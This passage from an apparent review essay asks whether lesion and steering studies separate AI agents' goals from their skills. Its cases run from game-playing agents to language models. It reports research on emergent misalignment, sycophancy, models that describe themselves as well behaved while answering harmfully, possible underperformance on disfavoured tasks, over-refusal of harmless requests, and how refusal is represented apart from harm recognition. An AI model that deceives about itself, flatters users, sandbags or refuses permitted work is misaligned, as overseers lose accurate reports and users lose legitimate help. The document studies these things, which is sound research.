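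A test that needs less work would use the existing mouse and its critic, which shares the layers containing the 11 channels. If a lesion makes the mouse pass the cheese while the critic's estimate still rises near it, the network can still detect the cheese. The estimate would serve the same purpose as skin conductance in patients who can't recognise faces. The researchers would first have to check that the undamaged critic responds to cheese outside the top right corner, which is far from certain because the CoinRun critic did not respond to the coin.

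### Damage that spares the goal

For a double dissociation, researchers also need a lesion that impairs an agent's skill and spares its goal. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, made the most promising candidates in another CoinRun agent. They found directions in the network's activations that responded to particular objects and edited the weights to remove them. If h is the list of activations at one position and v is the direction for buzzsaws, the next layer receives

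h − (v · h / |v|²) v,

which is h without its component along v. They then tested each edited agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had hit when it failed.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
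| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The two edits form a clear double dissociation between avoiding buzzsaws and avoiding left-moving enemies. The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies may be because enemies can change direction. Neither edit made the agent completely blind to the obstacle it targeted. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the failure rate only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the agent must have had other ways to detect them.

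Both edits damage a skill, so they can provide only half of a double dissociation between goals and competence. Whether they leave the goal intact is uncertain. The agent without the buzzsaw direction still completed about 87% of levels, which suggests that its goal had not changed. But the coin was at the end of every level, as in Langosco and colleagues' training, so completing a level doesn't show whether the original or the edited agent was seeking the coin. A proper test would put the coin and the end of the level in opposite directions, with no hazards in between, and compare which way the original and edited agents go.

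Hilton and colleagues describe their edits as making the agent blind, while Mini and colleagues describe similar channels as representing a goal. Yet both groups changed mid-network activations that mark the location of an object, either cheese that the mouse approaches or buzzsaws that the CoinRun agent avoids. If changing the cheese channels changes a goal, removing the buzzsaw direction might equally have removed a goal of avoiding buzzsaws, but blindness is the simpler interpretation of both edits.

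### Plans inside a Sokoban player

More recent work has looked at planning, which is a better example of competence than recognising one kind of hazard. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent built without an explicit model of the game. They trained simple classifiers called linear probes to predict from the activations for each square whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

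To check that the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a vector for moving along the long route to the first square of that route. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Route changed | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
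|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the three layers the researchers tried. The agent still put every box on a target but took longer than necessary, so the intervention changed how it reached its goal without changing the goal. This is close to the missing half of the dissociation, but the researchers gave the agent a different plan rather than damaging its ability to plan. The agent may also have treated the signal for "never" as a wall, in which case its planning still worked perfectly well.

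In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how such a network plans. Some channels store the direction a box will move from each square. The weights connecting these channels extend a route step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

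Researchers could therefore lesion competence precisely by disabling the weights that extend routes while leaving intact the activations that mark boxes and targets. The agent should then still push a box onto a neighbouring target but fail when the route is long. However, every target in Sokoban counts equally, so the agent has no choice of goals. To test whether the lesion spared the goal, researchers would need an agent that had learned in training to ignore a second kind of target.

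### Agents with several targets

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, studies an agent that plays the game Heist, where it collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to unlock the way to a gem. The researcher removed the locks and put each item in a separate arm of a cross-shaped maze, so the agent could go straight to any of them. The agent still went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

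Adding the same number to every activation in a layer changed that choice. In the last of the network's five convolutional layers, adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. At the extremes, it more often collected nothing, but otherwise it still found its way. This is better evidence for a separable goal than the maze agent provides, because this agent switched between real objects and kept most of its skill.

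The summary's explanation weakens that interpretation. Strongly negative activations mark regions the agent hasn't visited yet, and they rise towards zero as it collects the items there. Raising all the activations therefore makes the start of a game resemble a later stage. The agent may take the green key because the network represents the blue one as already collected. Its goal would then be the same, but its information about its progress would be wrong. This doesn't explain why lowering the activations leads the agent to the red key, and the summary has no firm explanation either.

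In another experiment, the researcher set activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze, and the agent avoided those regions no matter which item they contained. Zero is within the normal range for these channels, so unnatural values are less likely to explain the result. But an agent that avoids a place regardless of its contents has not lost its preference for one particular item.

The same channels in the network also respond to all four items, at different strengths. Lesioning single channels, which worked for buzzsaws, might therefore fail to separate the agent's targets even if the agent represents them distinctly.

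Some components may also serve both goals and competence. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. A good estimate depends on knowing what the agent can do, and a bad one can lead the agent to pursue a target it should have rejected. Damage to the component that makes these estimates would probably lower scores on both goal and skill tests, even if the rest of the network kept the two functions separate.

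*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict an agent's goals from its training. The study used more than 100 training procedures, many with several stages, and tested each resulting agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Agents like these could also help with lesion experiments. If two agents share their early training and differ only in a final stage that changes the goal, their units should still roughly correspond, and the weights that differ most would be good candidates for a goal component.

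### Both lesions in one agent

There may be no published experiment in which one lesion impairs a game-playing agent's goal but spares its skill, and another lesion in the same agent does the reverse. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reports a double dissociation, but between imitations of two psychiatric disorders. To imitate depression, Prasad penalized the agent for every step forward. At the two highest penalties, the share of forward moves fell from 81% to zero. To imitate addiction, Prasad gave the agent a bonus each time it visited a "drug" square. At the highest bonus, the agent spent 76% of its time there.

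These changes altered the reward during training rather than damaging a trained network. Each agent learned something different from the start, so the results can't show that one network has two parts that can fail separately. Both changes also affected motivation, and neither targeted a skill.

Prasad's experiment imitating anxiety in agents is more relevant. A penalty for having threats in view reduced how often the agents chose a valuable but dangerous goal from 73% to zero, yet they still completed the task by going to a safer goal. The agents kept their skill when their goal changed, but this is a single dissociation, and it also came from retraining.

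The Heist agent would be a good subject for the full experiment. The goal test could use the cross-shaped maze, with the four items at equal distances along short, straight arms. The skill test could use winding mazes with only one item each, so that the agent has no choice of target. Linear probes suggest where to make the lesions. They identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy from the fourth convolutional layer. For its next direction of movement, their accuracy was highest, at 67.3%, in a fully connected layer near the end of the network. A lesion of the convolutional layer might therefore change the agent's first choice in the cross without preventing it from finding a lone item, and a lesion of the later layer might do the reverse.

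The probe results also cast doubt on a clean separation. The probes predicted direction from the fourth convolutional layer almost as well, at 63.6%, and still identified the target from the later layer with 76.8% accuracy. Removing either whole layer would probably impair both functions, so the researchers would have to find separate subspaces within the layers and lesion those.

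## Reward neurons, character traits and preferences in language models

Researchers can infer a game-playing agent's goal from where it goes, but a language model produces text whatever its goal, if it has one. They have therefore looked for less direct signs of motivation, such as an internal estimate of reward, a character trait like flattery, or a ranking of possible outcomes. They have lesioned or suppressed the reward estimates and the traits, but have mostly studied the rankings only through behaviour.

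### Neurons that predict a correct answer

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for estimates of reward in models that solve problems step by step. They define the value of a partial answer as

V(s) = E[r | s],

where s is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and r is 1 if the final answer turns out to be correct and 0 if not. If the model would finish a half-written solution correctly in seven attempts out of ten, V is 0.7.

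To find where a model might store this number, they trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the activations of one layer and outputs an estimate of V. They used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the next one and the last estimate towards the actual reward. The error at step t is

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁),

where γ is a number just below 1. After training, they ranked the layer's neurons by how heavily the probe weighted them. The probe predicted success about as well from the top 1% as from the whole layer, and Xu and colleagues call these few "value neurons".

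Before the model writes anything, the probe is only modestly good at predicting whether the model's answer will be right. Given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, the probe gives the first a higher value about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Comparing question lengths alone achieves 62%. Value neurons may therefore partly reflect how hard a question looks.

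Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero and gave the model MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The intact model solved 75.2% of them. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of neurons chosen at random, or the ones that Wanda, a standard pruning method, ranked as most important.

| Layer lesioned | Value neurons | Random neurons | Wanda's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
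| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

The random lesions show that losing an arbitrary 1% of a layer does not have this effect. To see whether the damage was selective, the researchers ran two more reasoning tests and two factual recall tests on the model with the layer 2 lesion.

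| Test | Type | Intact | After the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

This is only a single dissociation, so reasoning could be more fragile than recall. A long solution fails if any step fails, while a factual answer may take only one step. If the lesion made the model go wrong at 5% of steps, the model would keep 95% of its accuracy on one-step answers but only 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, on 14-step solutions. The model kept the same share of its MATH500 score. The researchers also tested recall only after the layer 2 lesion, the mildest of the four. After a lesion in layer 5, the model solved 1.2% of problems and may also have been unable to recall facts.

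### Expecting success and wanting it

V is a forecast of whether the answer will be correct, so lesioning the "value neurons" does not necessarily remove motivation, despite their name. A runner can judge her chances of winning accurately without caring whether she wins. V resembles the critic in the CoinRun agent, which estimated future reward but did not choose the moves.

The tests also measured competence. Each question assigned the model a target, and the lesioned model reached it less often. A loss of drive would also lower scores. Short, abandoned answers would suggest that cause, whereas full attempts with wrong steps would suggest a loss of skill. Xu and colleagues did not include a separate goal test.

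Xu and colleagues also describe "dopamine neurons", whose activations predict the error δ instead of V. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had earlier studied such signals in Llama 3 70B. To calculate δ, Xu and colleagues had the model finish its answer several times from each paragraph break and compared its success rates before and after the paragraph. One neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. Zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers moved these peaks and dips, while zeroing a random 20% had little effect.

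This analogy is with dopamine's role in signalling unexpected reward, not the drive that Berridge calls wanting. When a program used the dopamine probe to pick the best of four candidate continuations after each paragraph, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for random picks. But the program made those choices, so we can't infer that the models use the signal on their own.

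Xu and colleagues call their lesion experiments preliminary and name two confounds. One is that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons. They did not settle this, but they compared value neurons in a base model with those in a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The two sets shared about 44% of their neurons, compared with 1% expected by chance, though most of each set still differed.

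The other confound is that value neurons may overlap with neurons that have very large activations, and zeroing those disrupts the model whatever their function. The researchers tried four other lesions based on earlier work on extreme activations and unusually influential weights. These lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for lesioning the value neurons in the same layer. Large activations are therefore unlikely to explain all of the damage. Replacing the value neurons' activations with those from another question would be a useful further check.

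### Subtracting a character trait

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers typically make one from the difference between activations with and without the trait, much as they make the directions for aphasia. Subtracting the vector while the model writes should suppress the trait. If the model's abilities remain intact, this looks like the goal half of a double dissociation.

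In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tried this on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). They also tested preventative steering, in which researchers add the vector while fine-tuning a model on examples of the trait, then remove it afterwards. The vector supplies the trait during training, so the weights need to change less to fit the examples.

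| Method | Trait before | Trait after | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the vector during writing | 4–34% | Below 6% | Text stayed coherent in five of six cases; MMLU not measured |
| Adding the vector during fine-tuning | 89–100% | 28–95% | MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points |

MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The table pairs each method with the largest dose Tang and colleagues used. In the sixth case, subtracting the hallucination vector from Llama 3.1 8B reduced its coherence score to 40%, while the other scores stayed above 89%.

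Subtraction resembles a lesion, but the researchers did not test the models they applied it to on MMLU. They did measure MMLU after preventative steering, but that method changes how a model learns instead of damaging a trained one, and it left much of the trait in place. So neither row shows a large loss of the trait alongside a preserved score on a test of ability.

Even preventative steering affected more than its target trait. In the 14-billion-weight model, steering with the hallucination vector reduced the success of harmful requests from 91.2% to 6.3%, although the model still hallucinated at a rate of 70%. A stable MMLU score doesn't rule out such side effects, because MMLU measures knowledge rather than what the model is disposed to do.

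Hallucination is also an awkward example of a trait. A model may invent an answer because it tends to bluff or because it can't detect that it lacks the information. The second cause is a lack of competence, so a vector that suppressed hallucination might do so by improving a skill.

### Ability tests that miss the damage

Standard benchmarks can also miss a loss of ability. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering towards unusual behaviour can make a model's writing collapse without affecting its MMLU score or its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model may still pick the right answer when it can no longer write a good paragraph.

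In other studies, scores hold up because of the method itself. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a model's personality to suit each conversation, and finds that scores on MMLU and a test of truthfulness stay the same or improve slightly. But the system applied almost no steering on MMLU, so that score gives little evidence of how a strong change of personality would affect performance.

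*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a gentler intervention called activation capping. The axis is a direction that separates a model's usual helpful character from other characters it can play. If v is this direction, scaled to length 1, capping replaces the activations h with

h + max(τ − v · h, 0) v.

With a threshold τ of 5, an activation with a component of 3 along the axis is raised by 2, while one with a component of 7 is unchanged. The intervention therefore acts only when the model drifts away from its usual character. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the developers of capping chose the threshold that best balanced safety and capability, so a small loss of ability is partly a result of that selection. Before treating the small loss as evidence of separate parts, we would need to know how many settings they tried and how much ability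 the model lost under the others.

### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it looks like a change of goal that leaves skills intact. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature that can steer an ordinary model towards such behaviour. In the model's training data, the feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

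*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tested features like this by strengthening them in well-behaved models and weakening them in misaligned ones. The researchers chose the strength that caused the most misalignment while making at most 10% of answers incoherent. Testing a feature in both directions can give good evidence that it affects behaviour, but reversing the sign of one intervention doesn't provide the other half of a double dissociation.

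There may also be no single misalignment component to remove. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a base model on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, then extracted a misalignment direction from each. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.28%. If both directions represented the same harmful goal, either ablation should have reduced the rate.

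A more basic difficulty is that harmful answers can come from ignorance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual tests can confuse misalignment with a loss of capability. A model that recommends the wrong dose of a drug may be trying to harm the patient, or fine-tuning may have damaged its knowledge of drugs. To distinguish these, researchers could ask the model to check other people's prescriptions. If it still spots the dangerous doses, it still has the knowledge but isn't using it. Domingues and colleagues instead tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, across eight models and 13 training sets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misaligned behaviour could misbehave in very different ways.

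The reverse lesion seems to be missing for both traits and misalignment. Han and colleagues' lesions of reasoning neurons would suit this purpose because they lowered reasoning scores far more than language scores. Researchers could make such a lesion in one copy of a model and subtract the sycophancy vector from another, then test both copies for sycophancy and reasoning. The sycophancy test should use questions that both copies can still answer correctly, because a model that can no longer do a sum may accept a user's wrong answer for reasons unrelated to sycophancy.

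### Preferences that do not change effort

Language models also express preferences. When researchers repeatedly ask a model to choose between two outcomes, its choices usually fit a consistent ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models work harder for the outcomes they rank highly.

The researchers tested seven models on four kinds of outcomes: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving the lives of people of various nationalities, saving the lives of animals of various species, and political policies. For each model and kind of outcome, they fitted a number u to every outcome so that a larger uᵢ − uⱼ means the model is more likely to choose outcome i over outcome j. On average, these numbers correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

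The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers compared pairs of entries written for the same task, where one prompt promised an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three other models judged which entry was better without seeing the promises. The percentages below leave out ties, which made up over half of these 8,400 comparisons.

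| Comparison | Wins for the first condition |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a maximum effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Called a "world-class" writer against a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the high-ranked outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any benefit is probably small. The exhortation succeeded, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. The exhortation lengthened the essays by an average of 17 words, compared with 0.3 for a high-ranked outcome.

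Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Entries written for high-ranked outcomes were no better than baseline entries, but the exhortation easily beat that baseline, so the models had not already reached their limit. Larger gaps between the outcomes did not reliably produce more wins. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

In *do llms have desires*, a post about the experiment, Ackerman explains that telling models to try harder had not improved their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. The researchers then looked for writing tasks on which it did, and used those. This selection makes the 76.8% higher than it would be on typical tasks, but it does not weaken the result for preferences, because a task on which effort can improve the result is the right place to look for an incentive effect.

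### Ranking without working

These models evaluate outcomes without working for them. They resemble Salamone's rats, which kept their preferences between foods when both were easy to get, while changes in dopamine affected how hard they worked. Rats without dopamine, which still react to sugar with pleasure but do not seek it, are a weaker match because choosing an outcome is not the same as enjoying it.

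The patients with auto-activation deficit are an even closer parallel to the models. They squeezed a grip normally when instructed to but did not squeeze harder for more money. Similarly, the models improved when instructed to but not for a better outcome. However, the patients had lost a function, while the models were intact and may never have had any link between preference and effort. Zhou and Ackerman did not lesion the models, so they dissociated two measures of behaviour, not two parts of a network.

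The models may also not have believed that anyone would fund the outcome, as a reader of Ackerman's post objected. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed doubt. The second point is stronger, because training may have made models write worse when a request mentions something like bioweapons research, whether or not they believe the promise.

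The preferences may partly result from how researchers ask about them. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticise the heavy reliance on two-option questions because the format mixes a model's real preferences with other influences. A model that has no preference between two outcomes still has to choose one. If it chooses by some consistent rule, its answers will form a neat ranking unrelated to effort.

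### Where preferences do predict behaviour

Preferences do affect behavior in some settings. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five models ranked 72 possible donation recipients, then tested the models in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on where to donate | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
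| Refusing to give that advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five |
| Answering reading questions to win money for the recipient | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, slightly worse in one, no clear effect in two |
| Harder tasks requiring several steps and tools | No significant effect in any model |

Even in the model with the clearest effect on reading, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% between the least and most preferred recipients. The test on harder tasks used only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect.

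The high correlation is unsurprising, because asking for advice about donations is nearly the same as asking the question that measured the preference. Slama and colleagues also told the models in that prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to apply their own preferences. Still, the result fits Zhou and Ackerman's. A model's ranking predicts what it chooses or recommends, but hardly affects how well it carries out a task someone else has set.

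One explanation Slama and colleagues offer is that training models to be helpful overwhelms any effect of their preferences. Another is that the preferences are associations learned from text, strong enough to settle a choice but not to drive sustained effort. Testing models with different amounts of helpfulness training could help decide between these explanations. If the training is suppressing the preferences, they should affect effort more in models that had less of it.

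### Asking models how motivated they are

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models* that seems to contradict Zhou and Ackerman's. They asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models gave similar ratings when asked again (average correlation 0.88). The ratings also correlated with the quality of the models' work, at 0.33 to 0.41 depending on how and when the researchers asked. Given a choice between two tasks, a model tended to pick the one it had rated higher.

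Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed the outcome, while Nahum and colleagues' correlations compare different tasks. Ackerman suggests that a model's motivation for a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. For example, a model asked to count to a billion will probably both report low motivation and do the job badly because the task is unsuitable.

Nahum and colleagues' own analysis supports this suspicion. They asked the models to rate separate aspects of motivation and found two underlying factors, which they call "want" (interest, challenge and value) and "able" (mastery and lack of fear). The two factors correlated at 0.66. Overall motivation correlated strongly with both (0.90 for want and 0.80 for able), so it can't show that motivation is separate from ability.

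Their experiment with short messages added before the same tasks provides a better comparison. Messages that called the work meaningless or futile reduced reported motivation, effort and quality. Encouraging messages, including a promise of $1,000, raised reported motivation but had mixed effects on performance. The promise of money also made models more likely to choose a task. So these incentives affected reports and choices more consistently than the work, much as in the other two studies. The discouraging messages had more effect, but one said there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction to do less.

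Both experiments suggest that giving a model a reason to do worse affects its performance more easily than giving it a reason to do better. In Zhou and Ackerman's data, high-ranked outcomes won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps. Ackerman attributes this to poor writing for the lowest-ranked policies rather than better writing for the favourites. Models may therefore perform below their ability when a task would serve something they have learned to avoid, even if they do not perform better when it would serve something they prefer.

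A model's self-reports can also be completely inconsistent with its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned six copies of a model, each on a different kind of harmful data. All six then gave harmful answers to many unrelated questions. The researchers showed each copy descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more.

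| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code, security advice or legal advice | 65–97% | 0% |

The copies in the second row behaved badly but described themselves as well behaved. In another experiment, training a model to claim consciousness before giving it the harmful data had nearly the opposite effect. The model described itself as more misaligned, but its rate of harmful answers barely changed. In a preliminary analysis, the direction predicting harmful behaviour and the direction predicting self-assessment were also nearly at right angles in every copy. But Saha and colleagues' work on motion and colour shows that a network may not use a direction that predicts its behaviour, so Weckauff and colleagues' finding needs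 support from a lesion experiment.

### A lesion for preferences

Slama and colleagues point out that their results are correlations, and suggest using steering to test for causes. A lesion would also test for causes, and could separate preference from ability. Researchers could use half of a model's choices between outcomes to find a subspace that represents its ranking, then ablate that subspace and test the model on the other half. Choosing between two options takes very little skill, so even a model that writes poorly could show its preferences.

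If the lesion removes a real preference component, the model's choices should stop following its old ranking, and its donation advice should change with them. Its essays should be as good as before, and should still improve when someone tells the model to try harder. A lesion of neurons chosen for their effect on writing should make the essays worse but leave the ranking intact.

The lesioned model would also have to correctly answer questions about the outcomes, such as whether saving 60 people saves more lives than saving one. Otherwise, its choices may have become random because it can no longer tell the outcomes apart, just as a mouse that walks past the cheese may not have seen it.

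## Recognising harm and refusing in language models

A language model may recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway, or refuse a harmless request that it has not recognised as harmful. This split resembles Capgras delusion, in which people can identify a familiar face but lack the usual emotional response to it. Recognising harm seems to be a competence and refusing seems to depend on a goal, so this pair is a natural place to look for a double dissociation.

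In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured both harm recognition and refusal in models' behaviour. They gave models 2,902 harmful requests, each spoken over a short video filmed from the user's point of view, as if the model were running on smart glasses. They recorded whether the model refused, and separately asked it what the user wanted to do, who might be hurt and how. A request counted as understood if the model identified the intended action and scored at least three out of five for describing the harm. The table gives percentages of all requests for four of the nine models.

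| Model | Understood, refused | Understood, answered | Not understood, refused | Not understood, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 36.7 |
| Baichuan 1.5 | 7.1 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 53.4 |

Together, the nine models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest. For Baichuan, the figures work out to 36% and 33%, so its refusals hardly depended on whether it understood the request.

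If refusal only needed a stronger harm signal than recognition does, models would sometimes answer requests they understood but would never refuse requests they did not understand. Models did both, but the refusals are weaker evidence because Baichuan often got the intended action wrong, which counted as a failure to understand even if it had detected some kind of harm. In at least one clear case, Baichuan refused a request about secretly recording someone and then classified it as harmless when asked.

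### Where a model represents each signal

These results come from intact models, so they don't show whether recognising harm and refusing depend on different parts of the model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations inside the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes activations for each one. After the user's request, a few formatting tokens mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last formatting token, just before the model starts its reply.

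They took two groups of requests as references, harmful ones that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. They then asked which group the exceptions resembled. One of their measures was

s = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₂),

where h is the list of activations for a request, c₁ represents the refused harmful group and c₂ the accepted harmless group. The cosine is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so a positive s means that the request looks more like the refused harmful ones.

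At the last token of the request, the model's representations of harmful requests it went on to accept still resembled those of other harmful requests, and its representations of harmless requests it went on to refuse resembled those of other harmless ones. At the last formatting token, the accepted harmful requests instead resembled the harmless group, and the refused harmless requests resembled the harmful group. The first position therefore seems to encode whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

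Zhao and colleagues point out another possible reading, that the second position also carries a judgement of harm, which happens to be wrong in exactly these cases. A model that refuses a harmless request because it misjudges the request as harmful would produce the same pattern. They had to intervene to decide between the two readings.

### What steering changed

The harm direction comes from the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the first position, and the refusal direction comes from the difference between refused and accepted requests at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only around 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees.

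Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions did different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, telling the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if not. The model normally answered "No" for a harmless request, such as making a cake. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

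This looks like a change in refusal that spares judgement, but "No" is also a natural word to refuse with. The researchers' conference slides include the harmful version of the test. When asked whether a request about making a bomb is harmful, the model normally answers "Certainly", but the refusal direction changes this to "No". This is probably because the direction pushes the model towards negative words whatever its judgement of the request, rather than because the model now judges a bomb harmless. In that case, the unchanged answer about the cake is not evidence about the model's judgement. Asking half the time whether the request is safe, so that "No" means harmful, would separate the two explanations.

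### What refusal depends on

Reblitz-Richardson (September 2026) extended this work to several model families in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. In GPT-OSS-20B, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.16, an angle of about 81 degrees. Steering along the harm direction reversed the judgement in 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% from Llama 3.1 8B. A stricter test compared the harm direction with a random direction at matched steering strength. In that test, steering Llama along the harm direction reversed none of its replies, so the causal evidence comes from the Qwen model.

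Reblitz-Richardson also asked what information refusal uses. The main experiment, on OLMo-3-7B, used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Resampling activations between the two requests shifts both the model's refusal signal and its moral judgement signal. The experiment then resampled only k directions from a moral subspace, which came from stories and statements with and without moral content, and measured

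R(k) = shift from resampling k moral directions / shift from resampling everything.

| Moral directions resampled | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R for moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| R for refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Resampling the harm direction alone gave 0.33 for refusal. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to use a harm signal and gain nothing from wider moral information, whereas moral judgement keeps gaining from it. But the contrast between the two rows is uncertain, because a direct test put the gap at 0.21 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero.

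In Llama 3.1, by contrast, refusal scored 0.85 and judgement 0.79. The harm direction alone gave only 0.59 for refusal, so refusal in this model seems to draw on broad moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell somewhere in between, but there were too few pairs for a conclusive result. In GPT-OSS, refusal was associated more with harm than with other moral content, but this finding was correlational and was not tested by resampling.

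A lesion aimed at refusal damaged moral judgement more in Llama than in OLMo, as expected if refusal and judgement overlap more in Llama. In OLMo, the judgement score was 0.73 with the lesion and 0.75 without it. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.604, while random lesions left it at about 0.747. Whether refusal can be damaged separately from judgement may therefore depend on the model.

### Why right angles are not enough

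Two directions at right angles can still be cause and effect. Suppose an early layer stores the harm signal H along one axis, and a later layer writes the refusal signal along another axis at right angles to it, as

R = max(0, H − 2).

When a request's harm value H is 1, the refusal signal R is zero. Adding 4 to H raises R to 3. The cosine between the harm and refusal axes is zero throughout, although refusal depends entirely on harm.

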